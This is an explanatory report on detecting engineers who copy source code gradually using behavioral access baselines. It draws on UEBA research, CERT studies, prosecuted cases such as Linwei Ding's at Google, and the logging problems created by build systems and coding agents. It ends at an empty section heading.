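# Detecting engineers who gradually copy source code: behavioral baselines of repository access

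## What access baselines are and why source code is a hard case

An access baseline is a statistical description of what a person or program normally reads on an organization's computers. Security teams compare new activity with the baseline and investigate large departures from it. Researchers developed the method in the 1980s to find intruders, and security teams now also use it to detect employees who are collecting source code, the text programmers write to build a company's products, to take away. Someone who downloads a whole system in the week before resigning causes a spike in the logs, while someone who copies slowly causes a much smaller change.

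An engineer at a large software company who has permission to read a system of 3,000 files, and real work to do in it, could copy the whole system in a year by taking about 250 files a month, or roughly a dozen each working day. The engineer would not need to steal a password or exceed any permission. The company logs every read, but the log entry is the same whether the engineer kept the file or only consulted it, so there may be no record that looks odd.

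An engineer who copies a system's 3,000 files over a year, about a dozen a day, probably wouldn't look unusual on any single day. Gates, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Insider Information Theft Using Features from File Access Logs*, analyzed a year of logs from a commercial source code repository with about two thousand users. They divided the year into periods of about a month. In the last period, the average user read some 600 different files, about 300 of them new to that user. A dozen files a day would be hard to notice at that volume. Even the monthly total of 250 might not stand out, because one person's reading can be ten or a hundred times heavier in one period than in the next. The yearly total might look odd, because one person would have read all 3,000 files of one system, but a long-serving maintainer of that system could reach the same total through legitimate work.

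*Gradual accumulation* is copying a system in small portions over months, so that no single day looks unusual. The usual goal is a *working copy*, enough of the system's code, configuration and build files to run or rebuild it elsewhere.

### Insiders and repositories

*Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018) collects about a dozen definitions of "insider". Some cover anyone with legitimate access to an organization's computers, and others include former employees and business partners. Some definitions of "insider threat" also include people who do harm by accident. For code theft, a narrower definition is enough: an *insider* is an employee or contractor who misuses access the organization has granted.

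The survey also describes an older division of malicious insiders into masqueraders, who use someone else's identity, and traitors, who misuse their own. The engineer in the example is a traitor. This matters for any method that relies on habits, because the engineer already has the habits that a masquerader would have to imitate.

A *repository* stores source code and its history of changes. In Git, the most common software for managing repositories, a *clone* copies the entire repository to the user's machine, and a *fetch* brings an existing copy up to date. An engineer who has made a clone therefore holds every file after one logged action, whether or not anyone opens them. Copying 250 files a month only makes sense where the system consists of many small repositories or where the server provides files one at a time. Google's server provides files one at a time from its main repository,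 a *monorepo*, which is one very large repository that holds most of an organization's code. According to *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, an article by Google engineers, this repository is far too large to clone. Most developers there browse the whole repository over the network and store only the files they change.

A *read event* is one logged instance of a person or program obtaining a file or a repository. Because one event can cover a single file or many thousands, counting events is a poor way to measure how much code someone has obtained.

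### Why permission does not settle the matter

Most organizations find it hard to prevent copying by limiting what people can read, because nobody can say in advance what an engineer will need. Gates and colleagues write that many employers grant more access than the job strictly requires, particularly to source code, because of the effort of anticipating those needs. Staff who build the software need to read nearly all of it. An engineer tracing a fault may have to follow it through components that belong to other teams, and people who can see earlier work can build on it instead of reinventing it.

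Google gave its engineers wider access to source code than most companies did. When it described its monorepo in the mid-2010s, all full-time engineers could see over 99% of the files, with tighter control for a small remainder such as business-critical algorithms. Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues (2018) surveyed 869 Google engineers for *Advantages and Disadvantages of a Monolithic Repository*, and 79% called the ability to search the company's code extremely important to the speed of their work.

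Google's engineers regularly read code from outside their own part of the company. Jaspan and colleagues used 2016 logs from Google's code-browsing tool to calculate how much of each engineer's reading fell outside their "product area", one of twelve large divisions of the company. The median engineer's share was 28%, and the top tenth had shares over 69%. Popular shared libraries explain part of this, but the median was still 18% after those and other common files were removed. These figures understate how much engineers read outside their own projects, because about 28,000 engineers were divided among only twelve areas.

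Google is an unusually open company, and the same study lists better access control among the benefits of keeping code in many separate repositories. A firm that accepts slower work can reduce how much code any one insider can reach, but this would do little to stop the engineer in the example, who needs the 3,000 files for the job. An access check evaluates each request separately, without considering what the engineer has already taken, so it allows the last file on the same grounds as the first.

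The remaining option is monitoring, in which the organization grants broad access, records how people use it, and searches the records for abuse. Google logs reads of its monorepo as well as changes, so administrators can later find out who opened a particular file. That lookup is easy when somebody already suspects a leak, but finding an engineer whom nobody suspects of copying code requires some idea of what suspicious reading looks like.

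### Rules and baselines

The simplest such idea is a *rule*, a condition written in advance, such as raising an alert when any account makes more than N clones in a day. Rules are easy to implement, and their alerts are easy to understand. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Google's system for detecting insider threats, acknowledges that rules work very well against the behavior they describe. But it argues that attackers' methods and a company's internal systems change too quickly for anyone to keep a complete set of rules up to date.

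The problem with a slow copier starts earlier, with the choice of N. The engineer makes no clones, so a limit on clones has no effect. If the security team instead sets N at ten files a day, the rule catches the engineer but also most of the honest staff, since 600 different files a month is nearly thirty each working day. A limit of a hundred files a day brings the alerts down to a manageable number but misses the engineer.

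A *baseline* replaces the fixed number with an estimate of what is normal for each person. If an engineer who usually reads 40 new files a month copies 250 extra files, the total rises to 290, about seven times the usual figure. If an engineer who usually reads 400 does the same, the total rises to 650, which could pass for a busy month. The same theft is therefore harder to detect when the engineer normally reads many files.

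An engineer's access can be compared with their own past access or with that of a *peer group*, the people whose access is used to judge what is normal for that engineer, such as members of the same team. If the first engineer's whole team had moved to a new project that month, everyone's count would have risen and the jump to 290 would have an innocent explanation. A baseline measures how unusual a reading is, but a person still has to find out why.

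### From Denning's model to UEBA

The idea goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which proposed keeping statistics on each user's past activity, such as how often an event occurs and how much time passes between events, and raising an alarm when new activity differs too much from that record. The model did not depend on any particular computer system or kind of attack.

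The research institute SRI International built a working system on it, the Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES). The project's final report, *A Real-Time Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES)* (Lunt, Tamaru and colleagues, 1992), starts from a weakness of access control that also troubles owners of source code. People can misuse their privileges even on very secure systems, and the misuse may show up only in the logs. Security officers at the time had to work through those logs in stacks of printouts.

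IDES kept a profile of each user's normal behavior and raised an alarm when current activity differed significantly from it. It also used expert rules describing known kinds of attack, because its developers expected profiles and rules together to detect more than either would alone. One copy monitored a network of workstations at SRI, and another monitored an IBM mainframe at the FBI. By 1992, the developers also planned to profile groups, so that IDES could flag a secretary who was not behaving like a "typical" secretary.

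Two features of IDES matter for detecting gradual copying. Its personal profiles were meant mainly to expose masqueraders, whose habits differ from those of the account's owner. IDES also updated the profiles daily, so that they changed as people's habits changed. This suits an honest engineer who moves to another project, but it also means that a patient thief's copying becomes part of the profile after some months.

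This work led to commercial software called *user and entity behavior analytics*, or UEBA, which scores people, accounts and machines by how far they depart from a baseline. IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* traces the term to the research firm Gartner in 2015. Earlier products had tracked only human users, and "entity" was added to cover servers and other devices. Gartner's *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics* (Sadowski, Litan and colleagues, 2018) describes products that compare behavior over time and with peer groups. They usually produce a risk score from 0 to 100, and reviewers start with the highest scores instead of working through alerts one by one. Gartner's analysts expected UEBA to disappear as a separate market by 2021 and continue as a feature of other security products.

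Sadowski and colleagues also wrote that profiling was "still not sufficiently proven" for developers, whose behavior can be highly irregular, and that organizations would have to keep relying partly on their own rules. They also warned that if a person is already misbehaving when profiling begins, the misbehavior becomes part of the baseline and no longer counts as a departure. The guide advises buyers to allow at least 30 days for a trial, partly so that the software can build its baselines. If those 30 days fell in the fourth month of an engineer's year of copying, the software would treat 250 extra files a month as normal.

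The technology has improved since 2018, when Google began running Facade. Kantchelian and colleagues report that it finds simulated attackers with very few false alarms. Facade learns which people tend to use which resources, and it can pick out a single access that does not fit. But it trains on logs of document access, database-table access and requests to internal network services, and its stated aim was to detect attacks lasting from a single event to some days. It also assumes that a rogue employee behaves unusually for someone with the same role and access, which may not be true of the engineer in the example, at least on any given day.

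The experiments by Gates and colleagues do use source code, but the thefts are again sudden. The smallest simulated theft added about 500 files to a single period, twice what the engineer takes in a month. Their "patient" attacker reads a file from the target directory ahead of time, so that the directory looks familiar, and then still takes everything in one period. This test is some evidence of how easily a thief can tamper with a baseline, but very little evidence about copying spread over a year.

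### Judging a detector

Three measures describe how well such a system works. *Recall* is the share of thefts, whether real or simulated for a test, that the system flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are actually thefts. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent events or people that the system flags.

In a hypothetical company with 1,000 honest engineers and four who are copying code, a detector flags 20 people, two of whom are copiers. Recall is 50% because the detector found two of the four copiers. Precision is 10% because only two of the 20 people flagged are copiers. The false positive rate is 1.8% because the detector flagged 18 of the 1,000 honest engineers. A vendor could report this result as a 1.8% false positive rate, while a reviewer could report it as 10% precision.

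False positive rates also depend on what is being counted. For Facade, Kantchelian and colleagues report a rate as low as 0.0003% for single events and below 0.01% for users per day. Neither number converts directly into the chance that an honest engineer comes under suspicion at some point in a year, which is the relevant figure for a detector of gradual accumulation.

### Why source code is harder than most data

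Three things make source code theft hard to detect from access patterns. First, engineers read widely for good reasons, so wide reading is weak evidence of theft. Second, programs read code in bulk. Automated build-and-test systems generate most of the traffic to Google's monorepo, and coding agents (AI systems that read, search and edit code to carry out a task) also read far more than a person would. Third, thefts are so rare that reviewers can spend most of their time investigating honest people, even when the detector has a very low false positive rate.

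## How engineers have taken proprietary material, and over what time

The best-known figures on when insiders steal come from CERT, a security program at Carnegie Mellon University that has collected cases of insider crime since 2001, largely from US court records and news reports. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire et al., 2013) covers 48 thefts of intellectual property, a category that includes source code, business plans and customer lists. In more than half the cases, the insider took at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving.

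The same paper contains a more ambitious estimate, based on far fewer cases, that a company could catch about 70% of these thieves by reviewing only their last two months of activity. CERT's database held 93 thefts of intellectual property at the time. The researchers excluded 45 because the events had not happened in the order the study required or the file did not record the order, and another 22 because the dates were missing or inexact. For the remaining 26, they counted the days between the insider's last known theft and last day of employment.

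They then found that a geometric distribution best matched the 26 gaps. This distribution describes waiting for an event that has the same chance of happening each day. Counting backward from departure, each day had about a 2.05% chance of being the day of the last theft, provided that no later day was. The share of last thefts within the final *n* days is then 1 − (1 − 0.0205)^*n*, or about 71% for 60 days and 35% for three weeks. The researchers drew 1,000 simulated data sets from the distribution and got similar results, 70% and "slightly more than 30%".

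However, the curve fit the data poorly. If the gaps had followed it, a mismatch this large would have occurred less than 2% of the time. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the simulation is still a better guide than the 26 raw numbers. That seems optimistic, since drawing more samples from a doubtful curve adds no information about real thieves. "Catch" also overstates the 70% result, which is the share of last thefts that fell inside the window. The researchers left it to later work to determine how a reviewer would tell those thefts from ordinary activity.

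For gradual accumulation, the bigger problem is that the study dates the *last* theft. If the engineer who copies 250 files a month continued for a year and stopped a few days before leaving, the study would record a gap of a few days, the same as for someone who took all 3,000 files in the final week. A review of the last 60 days would cover only about 500 of the first engineer's files. The CERT figures therefore don't measure how many thieves started early, and slow copiers who continued to the end would raise the 70% figure.

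Moore and colleagues chose the last theft because they assumed that most of the harm comes after the insider leaves, so a company that catches the thief before then can still act. But a company that finds only the last 500 files may not know that it has another 2,500 to recover.

The data also predate the spring of 2013 and are only partly about code. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) examined 50 thefts from the same database and found that 44% of the insiders were engineers or scientists, 18% managers, 14% salespeople and only 10% programmers. Work email and removable media were the most common ways of taking the material, each used in 30% of cases. Moore and colleagues planned to add newer cases, but the existing 26 thefts from that period are a weak basis for predicting how an engineer would copy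 a repository in 2026.

### Reviewing people who resign

Because of this timing, CERT recommended examining people's recent activity when they resign. Human resources tells the security team that someone is leaving, and the team searches that person's logs for signs of theft. Hanley and Montelibano (2011) give a worked example for email in *Insider Threat Control*. Their search finds accounts that the company is closing and lists messages from the previous 30 days that went to outside addresses and were larger than 50,000 bytes, a limit they call a somewhat arbitrary starting value.

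They warn against running such a search on all staff because it would produce many false positives. Plenty of honest employees send large attachments to outsiders. Searching only employees who have resigned narrows the search to a small group at a time when theft is more likely. A company with 1,000 engineers that loses a tenth of them each year would do about two reviews a week, few enough for a person to do each one properly.

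The same trigger would work for source code, with read events in place of email, and the review could go back much further than 30 or 60 days. Moore and colleagues found that looking back more than about 130 days caught few additional thieves, but that is because they used the date of each thief's last theft. When the copying is slow, most of the evidence is in the earlier months.

A review triggered by resignation misses insiders who pass code to a competitor while keeping their jobs, a group CERT left to later work. It also comes late for slow copiers, who may have already moved most of the code outside the company by the time they resign.

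### Three earlier cases

Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, copied code in a burst. He had worked on the bank's high-speed trading system for two years when a startup in the same business hired him. In his last days at Goldman, in June 2009, he sent more than 500,000 lines of the system's source code to a server in Germany. Goldman found the transfer in its network records, and the FBI arrested him about four weeks after he left. A federal appeals court overturned his conviction in 2012 because the laws prosecutors had used did not cover what he did, but there was little dispute that he had copied the code.

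Jiaqiang Xu worked as a developer at IBM from 2010 to 2014, with access to the closely held source code of a file system that spreads data across many computers. IBM's monitoring did not expose him. After he resigned, the FBI heard that someone in China claimed to have the code, and undercover officers posing as customers obtained a working copy of the software through him. Xu pleaded guilty in 2017, and a judge later sentenced him to five years in prison. Prosecutors did not say in their announcements whether he took the code in a day or over several years.

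Gary Min, a research chemist at DuPont, took documents rather than code, but his case illustrates reading outside one's job. Between August and December 2005, while arranging to join a competitor, he opened about 16,700 documents and 22,000 abstracts in the company's research library, most of them unrelated to his own research. He used the library about fifteen times as heavily as the next most active person. Almost any baseline would have flagged this, but DuPont was not running one and discovered it only after he gave notice.

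### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented case of gradual copying is Linwei Ding's. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019, and he helped develop software that lets graphics chips run efficiently in the data centers where Google trains AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), his job gave him authorized access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform, and the models that ran on it.

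Ding took notes from the start, about his work and about things like self-help books. According to The Wire China's reporting on his trial, he habitually copied text and screenshots from internal documents into notes on his work laptop. In August 2020 he began talking to a recruiter in China. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that prosecutors told the jury he copied confidential documents over the 18 months ending in April 2023, which would mean the copying began in late 2021.

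The uploads began later, on May 21, 2022, when Ding moved 129 files of notes to a personal account. That same month, he had a video call with the chairman of a Beijing startup. He uploaded more files in each of the next two months, for a total of nearly 600. The startup offered him the job of chief technology officer that June, and he spent the winter in China helping it raise money. He uploaded a second batch in 2023, around the time he was setting up his own company. The indictment dates the last upload to May 2, 2023, though prosecutors later said the uploads ended in April.

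Ding therefore collected material over about a year and a half and moved it out in a few large batches. Upload monitoring could have detected the batches, but a baseline of what he read would have had to detect the collecting. Prosecutors eventually counted 1,255 documents, which, spread evenly over 18 months, is about 70 a month, or three or four each working day. He probably opened more internal pages than that, because he had put these files together himself and they contained 4,374 screenshots. Even so, his pace was probably closer to the imaginary engineer's dozen files a day than to Min's.

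#### How Google found out

Google noticed one transfer while Ding still worked there. On December 2, 2023, he uploaded 66 files to another personal account. The Wire China reports that some of them contained information about employees, which made security staff suspect he was changing jobs and might recruit his colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on December 8. Ding said he was not leaving, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material in his possession. The investigator closed the case, unaware of the earlier uploads.

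Ding resigned on December 26. A few days later, somebody outside Google told the company that he had presented his own startup to investors in Beijing the month before. Google then cut off his access and searched his older network records, and it found the main series of uploads, from 2022 and 2023, only through that search. Google had detected only the 66 files without the tip, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits it with detecting the theft.

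Google security staff gave two explanations at the trial for why monitoring missed Ding's copying. One was the volume of data, with a single logging system recording about 3 trillion data points a day and the software that tracked uploads and downloads recording six million events a day. The other was that his copies lacked the identifying information that the upload monitor checked for. The testimony concerned software that inspects what leaves a computer, not what an engineer reads, so the case does not show whether an access baseline would have caught him.

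Ding's case shows how misleading the date of the last theft can be. The December upload came 34 days before his planned last day, January 5, 2024. A 60-day review would have covered the 66 files that Google already knew about but none of the 1,255 documents from the earlier series, which had ended eight months before his last day. By the measure that Moore and colleagues used, that review would still have caught him. A longer search found the earlier documents because Google still had the records. If it had kept only twelve months of them, it would have lost the trace of the first batch, nearly half of the total.

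#### How much he took, and what it was

Reports of the case give very different totals. The March 2024 indictment put the number at more than 500 files, and the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* raised it to more than 1,000 in February 2025. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives 1,255 documents, with an estimated 14,000 pages. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) gives 14,000 *files*, almost certainly a mistake for pages.

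After the verdict, the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* listed the amount taken as "more than two thousand pages". This lower figure counts only the pages containing trade secrets, which The Wire China puts at 2,425. The charges concerned 105 documents.

This material was mostly documentation, such as design specifications for Google's chips and for the software that manages them. Ding did not clone a repository or take a working copy of the system. A defense expert testified that it was "very implausible" that someone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. Prosecutors argued that the documents would still have let him skip large parts of the design work. A working copy requires a more complete set of files, and taking such a set might be easier to notice than Ding's copying was.

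#### The verdicts

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria denied Ding a new trial in June. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes the judge as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant the uploads to benefit himself and his company.

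In August the judge acquitted Ding on the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The seven theft convictions stand, and Ding is appealing. He was sentenced to one year minus one day in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

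### The thieves nobody caught

All of these people were caught, so they are a poor sample of those who steal. Many known thefts also never reach the public record. Hanley and colleagues cite a survey in which organizations had handled 72% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring, and some of those they publicize involve unusually sensitive technology. For example, the US Department of Justice announced a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who had transferred more than 3,600 files from a company that developed missile-detection technology.

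If slow thefts are harder to find, they will look rarer among known cases than they are. Suppose 100 engineers steal code, half in a final burst and half over a year. If companies find 60% of the bursts but only 10% of the slow thefts, the known cases will consist of 30 bursts and five slow thefts. Bursts would then make up six out of seven known cases, although they are only half of all the thefts. Nobody knows the actual detection rates, so nobody can correct the published figures for this effect.

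How companies search can add to the distortion. A security team that follows CERT's advice and examines the last 30 days of each departing employee's activity will mostly find thefts from those 30 days, which then seem to confirm that thieves act just before they leave. The timing study's 26 cases were also limited to insiders who had left before anyone discovered the theft, so they exclude anyone caught while still employed.

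### Three patterns for a detector

Despite these gaps, the cases show that a detector has to handle at least three patterns, which differ in how long the copying lasts and whether the material is part of the person's own work.

One pattern is a burst of copying before an engineer leaves, as in Aleynikov's case. The engineer copies a large amount compared with their usual activity, and the security team knows whom to check once they resign. Most published tests of detectors simulate similar bursts, including the sudden thefts that Gates and colleagues added to their repository logs.

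Another sign is a long series of reads outside the person's job. Min's reading lasted about four months and would have stood out by its volume alone. A more careful thief could read far less each day, but the files would still come from systems unrelated to that person's work. The longer this continued, the harder it would be to explain as curiosity or a search for a shared library.

The hardest pattern to detect is copying over a long period from files related to the engineer's own job, as Ding did and Xu may have done. The subject of the files gives no clue, and comparing the engineer with colleagues may not help much, because they have reason to open the same files. Prosecutors alleged that Google limited the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. Ding's lawyers countered that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, according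 to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Either way, he was one of many people who could open them without breaking an access rule.

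## Recording who has read which code, with people and machines apart

A security team needs a record of what an engineer has read to compare it with a baseline, and that record is often poor. A server doesn't log what engineers do with code already on their laptops. Many of the requests it does log come from build servers and coding agents, and some of these are logged under the name of an engineer who never looked at the files.

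### What a clone hides

GitHub, the most widely used code-hosting service, logs Git activity by repository. Its *Audit log events for your organization* lists three Git events: clone, fetch and push (an upload of changes). An engineer who clones the 3,000-file system therefore leaves one log entry, and can then read the files, search them or copy them to another folder without contacting the server again.

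In this situation, a baseline has no gradual accumulation to detect, because the engineer has had the complete system since the first day, for good reasons. The theft consists of moving the copy off the laptop. Monitoring software there might detect the move, but the repository's log can't show it.

The log shows file-by-file copying when an engineer reads code on a web page, opens a result in a code-search tool, or uses a *virtual file system*, which displays a remote repository as if it were a local folder and downloads each file when a program opens it. Over 80% of the users of Google's monorepo used such a system, according to *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*. A virtual file system may also store recently opened files close to the engineer, and the server then does not log later readings of them. This matters little here, because only the first reading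 of a file adds to the code an engineer has accumulated.

If a company splits its code into many repositories, any server that logs clones will show an engineer copying them one at a time. Google keeps the code for its Android operating system in more than 800 repositories, outside its monorepo. An engineer who cloned three each working day would have them all in a little over a year. Whether this would look unusual depends on how many repositories people need to build the product. If they need every repository, each new recruit clones all 800 in the first week, and a thief's clones look the same in the log as a recruit's. If most engineers need only ten, it is worth asking why someone has cloned 50.

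### Choosing what to count

Where the server delivers single files, the file is the best unit for detecting gradual accumulation. A working copy consists of particular files, so a security team can list them and count how many a person has. The main drawback is that a ten-line settings file counts as much as a 5,000-line file containing the company's best idea.

Counting directories instead of files gives steadier numbers. An engineer who opens 20 files in one directory is probably doing one piece of work, and the count rises by one instead of 20. But this also makes a thief's numbers steadier. If the 3,000-file system has 25 files in each directory, the engineer who copies 250 files a month touches about ten directories, the same count as an honest colleague who opens one file in each of those ten.

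Counting repositories is the only choice when the log contains nothing but clones and fetches. It works well for a company with hundreds of small repositories, but it can't distinguish between engineers in a monorepo, where everyone's count is one.

Bytes are the worst unit for measuring slow copying. In 2015, Google's codebase had about two billion lines in nine million source files, or roughly 220 lines a file. At 40 characters a line, a month's 250 files would come to a little over two megabytes. A single file of test data could be larger than everything the thief copies in a year. The size of a Git fetch also depends on what the user's machine already has, since the server sends only the missing data, in compressed form. Byte counts are still useful for noticing a sudden bulk transfer when the log has no file names.

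A company that can log access to individual files should do so, even if it plans to count directories or repositories, because it can add up the files later but can't recover file names from a total. It also has to decide what counts as obtaining a file. A sensible rule is to count a file when the server has delivered its contents, ignore directory listings, and record search results separately, since these may show only a few lines of each file.

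### A record of what each person has obtained

A raw log shows what happened at a given time. To detect gradual accumulation, the team needs a different table, with one row for each combination of person and file. Each row contains the date the person first obtained the file, the latest version they received and how they got it. When someone clones a repository, the team adds a row for every file in it, because the person now has them all. If one person has two accounts, or returns as an employee after working as a contractor, the rows should be under one name.

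Most of the work in building this table is removing duplicates. Programs often request the same thing many times, and opening one web page can set off dozens of further requests. For Facade, Google's detector, Kantchelian and colleagues keep one action per person and resource in each two-hour period. Together with other filtering, this reduces a year of logs from about 10 trillion actions to 10 billion. A record of accumulation can keep even less, storing only the first reading and the most recent one. If people read new material at the rate Gates and colleagues found, the table for their 2,000 users would grow by roughly seven million rows a year, and an ordinary database can hold decades of rows at that rate.

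Some of Facade's other simplifications would be a mistake here. It discards anything that more than 2,000 people open in a day, and the first access anyone makes to a resource. These rules make sense for judging whether a single access is strange, but a working copy needs widely shared files as well as rare ones, and a thief who is the first to open a new file still obtains it.

#### Files that move or change

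If the record identifies files by path, renaming them causes false alarms and hides real copying. In Google's monorepo, a file's path identifies it, and an engineer can move an entire project in a single change. Suppose a team moves the 3,000-file system on a Monday. Everyone who works on the system appears to read many new files that week, and a thief who had already copied half of it appears to have none of the files at the new location.

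The solution is to give each file a permanent number that stays with it when it moves. Git complicates this because it doesn't store renames. It infers them by comparing the contents of files that disappeared with those that appeared. If a file moved without changing, its *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, stays the same and the match is certain. If someone moved and edited the file in the same change, the match is a guess based on how similar the two versions are.

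Hashes also identify duplicate files. Google's monorepo contained about a billion files in 2015, but only nine million were unique source files. The rest included copies made for software releases, deleted files, documentation and data. An engineer who reads the same file in three release copies has obtained one file, so the table should have one row for it.

An edited file should still count as the same file, even though its hash changes every time someone alters a line. Google's engineers changed about 250,000 files a week in 2014. If each new version counted as a new file, the maintainers of frequently edited systems would have the highest totals in the company just for rereading their own code. Counting files by their permanent number avoids this, and the version stored in the row shows whether a person's copy is recent enough to be useful.

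#### Keeping it long enough

Short log retention can erase the evidence of slow copying before anybody looks for it. GitHub's cloud service keeps most audit log events for up to six months but Git events for only seven days, according to its *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs*. An engineer who cloned a different one of a system's 40 repositories every eight days would have the whole system in less than a year, and the log would never contain more than one of those clones at a time.

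A company can avoid this by streaming the events to its own storage as they happen. GitHub's *What are audit logs?* states that when a company runs GitHub on its own servers, the logs are kept indefinitely unless the owner sets a limit. However, GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise* explains that administrators can also turn Git events off, so a security team shouldn't assume that the archive holds years of clone records.

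The table of first readings is small enough to keep after the company deletes the raw log, but without the log the team can't correct mistakes in the table, such as a missed rename. It seems reasonable to keep the raw events for at least as long as the slowest theft the company hopes to find. Linwei Ding's first uploads were about 19 months old when Google found them.

### How much machines read

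Even a complete log mostly records the activity of programs. When Google wrote about its monorepo, the system handled an average of 500,000 queries a second on a working day and 800,000 at its busiest. The average is about 20 queries a second for each of the company's 25,000 developers, far more than people could generate by reading code. Most of this traffic came from continuous integration (CI) systems, which automatically build and test code after each change. The article doesn't give the exact automated share of reads, but automated systems made 24,000 changes to the code a day and people made 16,000.

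These numbers are about a decade old, describe a company with unusually heavy automation, and predate coding agents, which most engineers now use. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July, found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a lower figure, 59% at any frequency, up from 31% a year earlier. Its respondents were not all developers, which may explain part of the gap. Even by the lower figure, many engineers no longer work the way a baseline built from 2024 logs describes.

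#### Files per task

An agent fixing a small bug opens few files. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models a standard set of real bugs from open-source projects. The models opened an average of 4.8 files per bug, ranging from 1.7 for GPT-4.1 to 17.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers rearranged the code without changing what it did, for example by routing connections between files through several others, the average rose to 13.2. A company's older systems may resemble the rearranged code more than the original, and its engineers also give agents larger jobs than fixing one bug.

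Logs of everyday use give somewhat higher numbers. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, in which agents used their file-reading tools about 294,000 times, or about 16 times a session. That count includes repeated readings of the same file but leaves out files that agents displayed with ordinary shell commands. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 635,886 sessions on GitHub's cloud service, where agents run on GitHub's machines instead of the developer's. An average session had 45.6 tool calls, of which about 40%, or 18, were for viewing, editing or searching files.

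Averages are a poor guide to any particular session, though. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded how 43 developers used agents over about eight months in *TraceLab*. The median session had 25 tool calls, the mean was 101, and the busiest 1% of sessions each had more than about 1,400. An engineer who starts one of those sessions may cause more code to be read in an afternoon than in the previous month.

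Server logs also depend on where the code is stored. An agent working in an existing clone causes no reads on the server, however many files it opens. On a virtual file system, a single search command can open every file in a large directory, and the server may log thousands of reads. The studies count agents' actions, so a security team can't use those counts to estimate server traffic without knowing how its own storage works.

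None of these studies involved theft, but they indicate how much ordinary machine reading happens alongside slow copying. A dozen extra files a day is fewer than an agent typically reads in one session.

### Agents that use an engineer's credentials

An agent running on an engineer's laptop normally uses the engineer's stored password or access token, so the server logs its requests under the engineer's name. The same is true of a script the engineer wrote to update 50 repositories overnight. The log correctly records whose credentials were used, but not who or what chose the files.

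This can lead a security team to raise false alarms or miss real copying. An honest engineer who adopts an agent suddenly appears to read a hundred times as much code as before. An insider can ask an agent to go through the target system, and the reading looks like other engineers' use of agents. The request may not look suspicious either. When Baumann and colleagues sorted developers' prompts by purpose, understanding existing code was the most common specific purpose, at 18% of all prompts.

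Kantchelian and colleagues tested the effect of wrongly attributed events by mixing random pairings of people and resources into the training data of the Facade detector. Detection clearly worsened once these pairings made up 1% or more of the supposedly normal events. They compare this to a company where 1% of logged events are attributed to random people, which they consider unacceptable in normal operation. Agent reads could make up far more than 1% of the events under an engineer's name, but they usually resemble the engineer's own work, so they might harm a system like Facade less than random errors do. The simulated attacks lasted two weeks, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about copying over a year.

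### Ways to separate the reads

#### Separate identities

The most basic remedy is to give each program its own account, or machine identity. CI systems often have one already, as do cloud agents on GitHub. Richards and colleagues found that 98.8% of the workflow runs behind these agents' sessions belonged to the account of GitHub's own Copilot agent. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents had separate accounts. The researchers had to use workflow run records to identify the agent, because the task records did not include it. A security team that collects only task records would therefore be unable to tell which agent was involved.

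Giving a program its own machine identity keeps its reading out of the engineer's baseline, but it can also hide which engineer is using the program. If 500 engineers share one agent account, the team can learn almost nothing about any one of them from the account's total. The agent may also have wider access than the engineer using it, which could let the engineer obtain files that the server would otherwise refuse to deliver.

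When scripts have to run under a person's account, giving each script its own access token partly separates their activity from the person's. GitHub's audit events have fields for the type of automated access and a hash of the token, so a team can tell two scripts apart without storing the tokens. This relies on engineers using the right token for each job, which an insider who is copying code has no reason to do.

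#### Session labels

A session label connects an agent's actions to the task and the person they were done for. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes fields that mark the actor as an AI agent, identify the session, and name the person who initiated the event. With these, a team can add up everything that agents did for one engineer across hundreds of sessions. GitHub shows events from the last 180 days, so a company that wants a year-long total must save them elsewhere.

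A label can be lost when one agent hands work to another. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent passed at least one task to a *subagent*, a second agent that it started. If the subagent's requests don't carry the original label, nobody can connect the code it read to the engineer.

Even a complete label doesn't show whether the task needed the files, because the engineer writes the task. An engineer copying the code could write "explain how the billing system works", which would be a reasonable request from someone joining the billing team.

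#### Baselines for each job or agent

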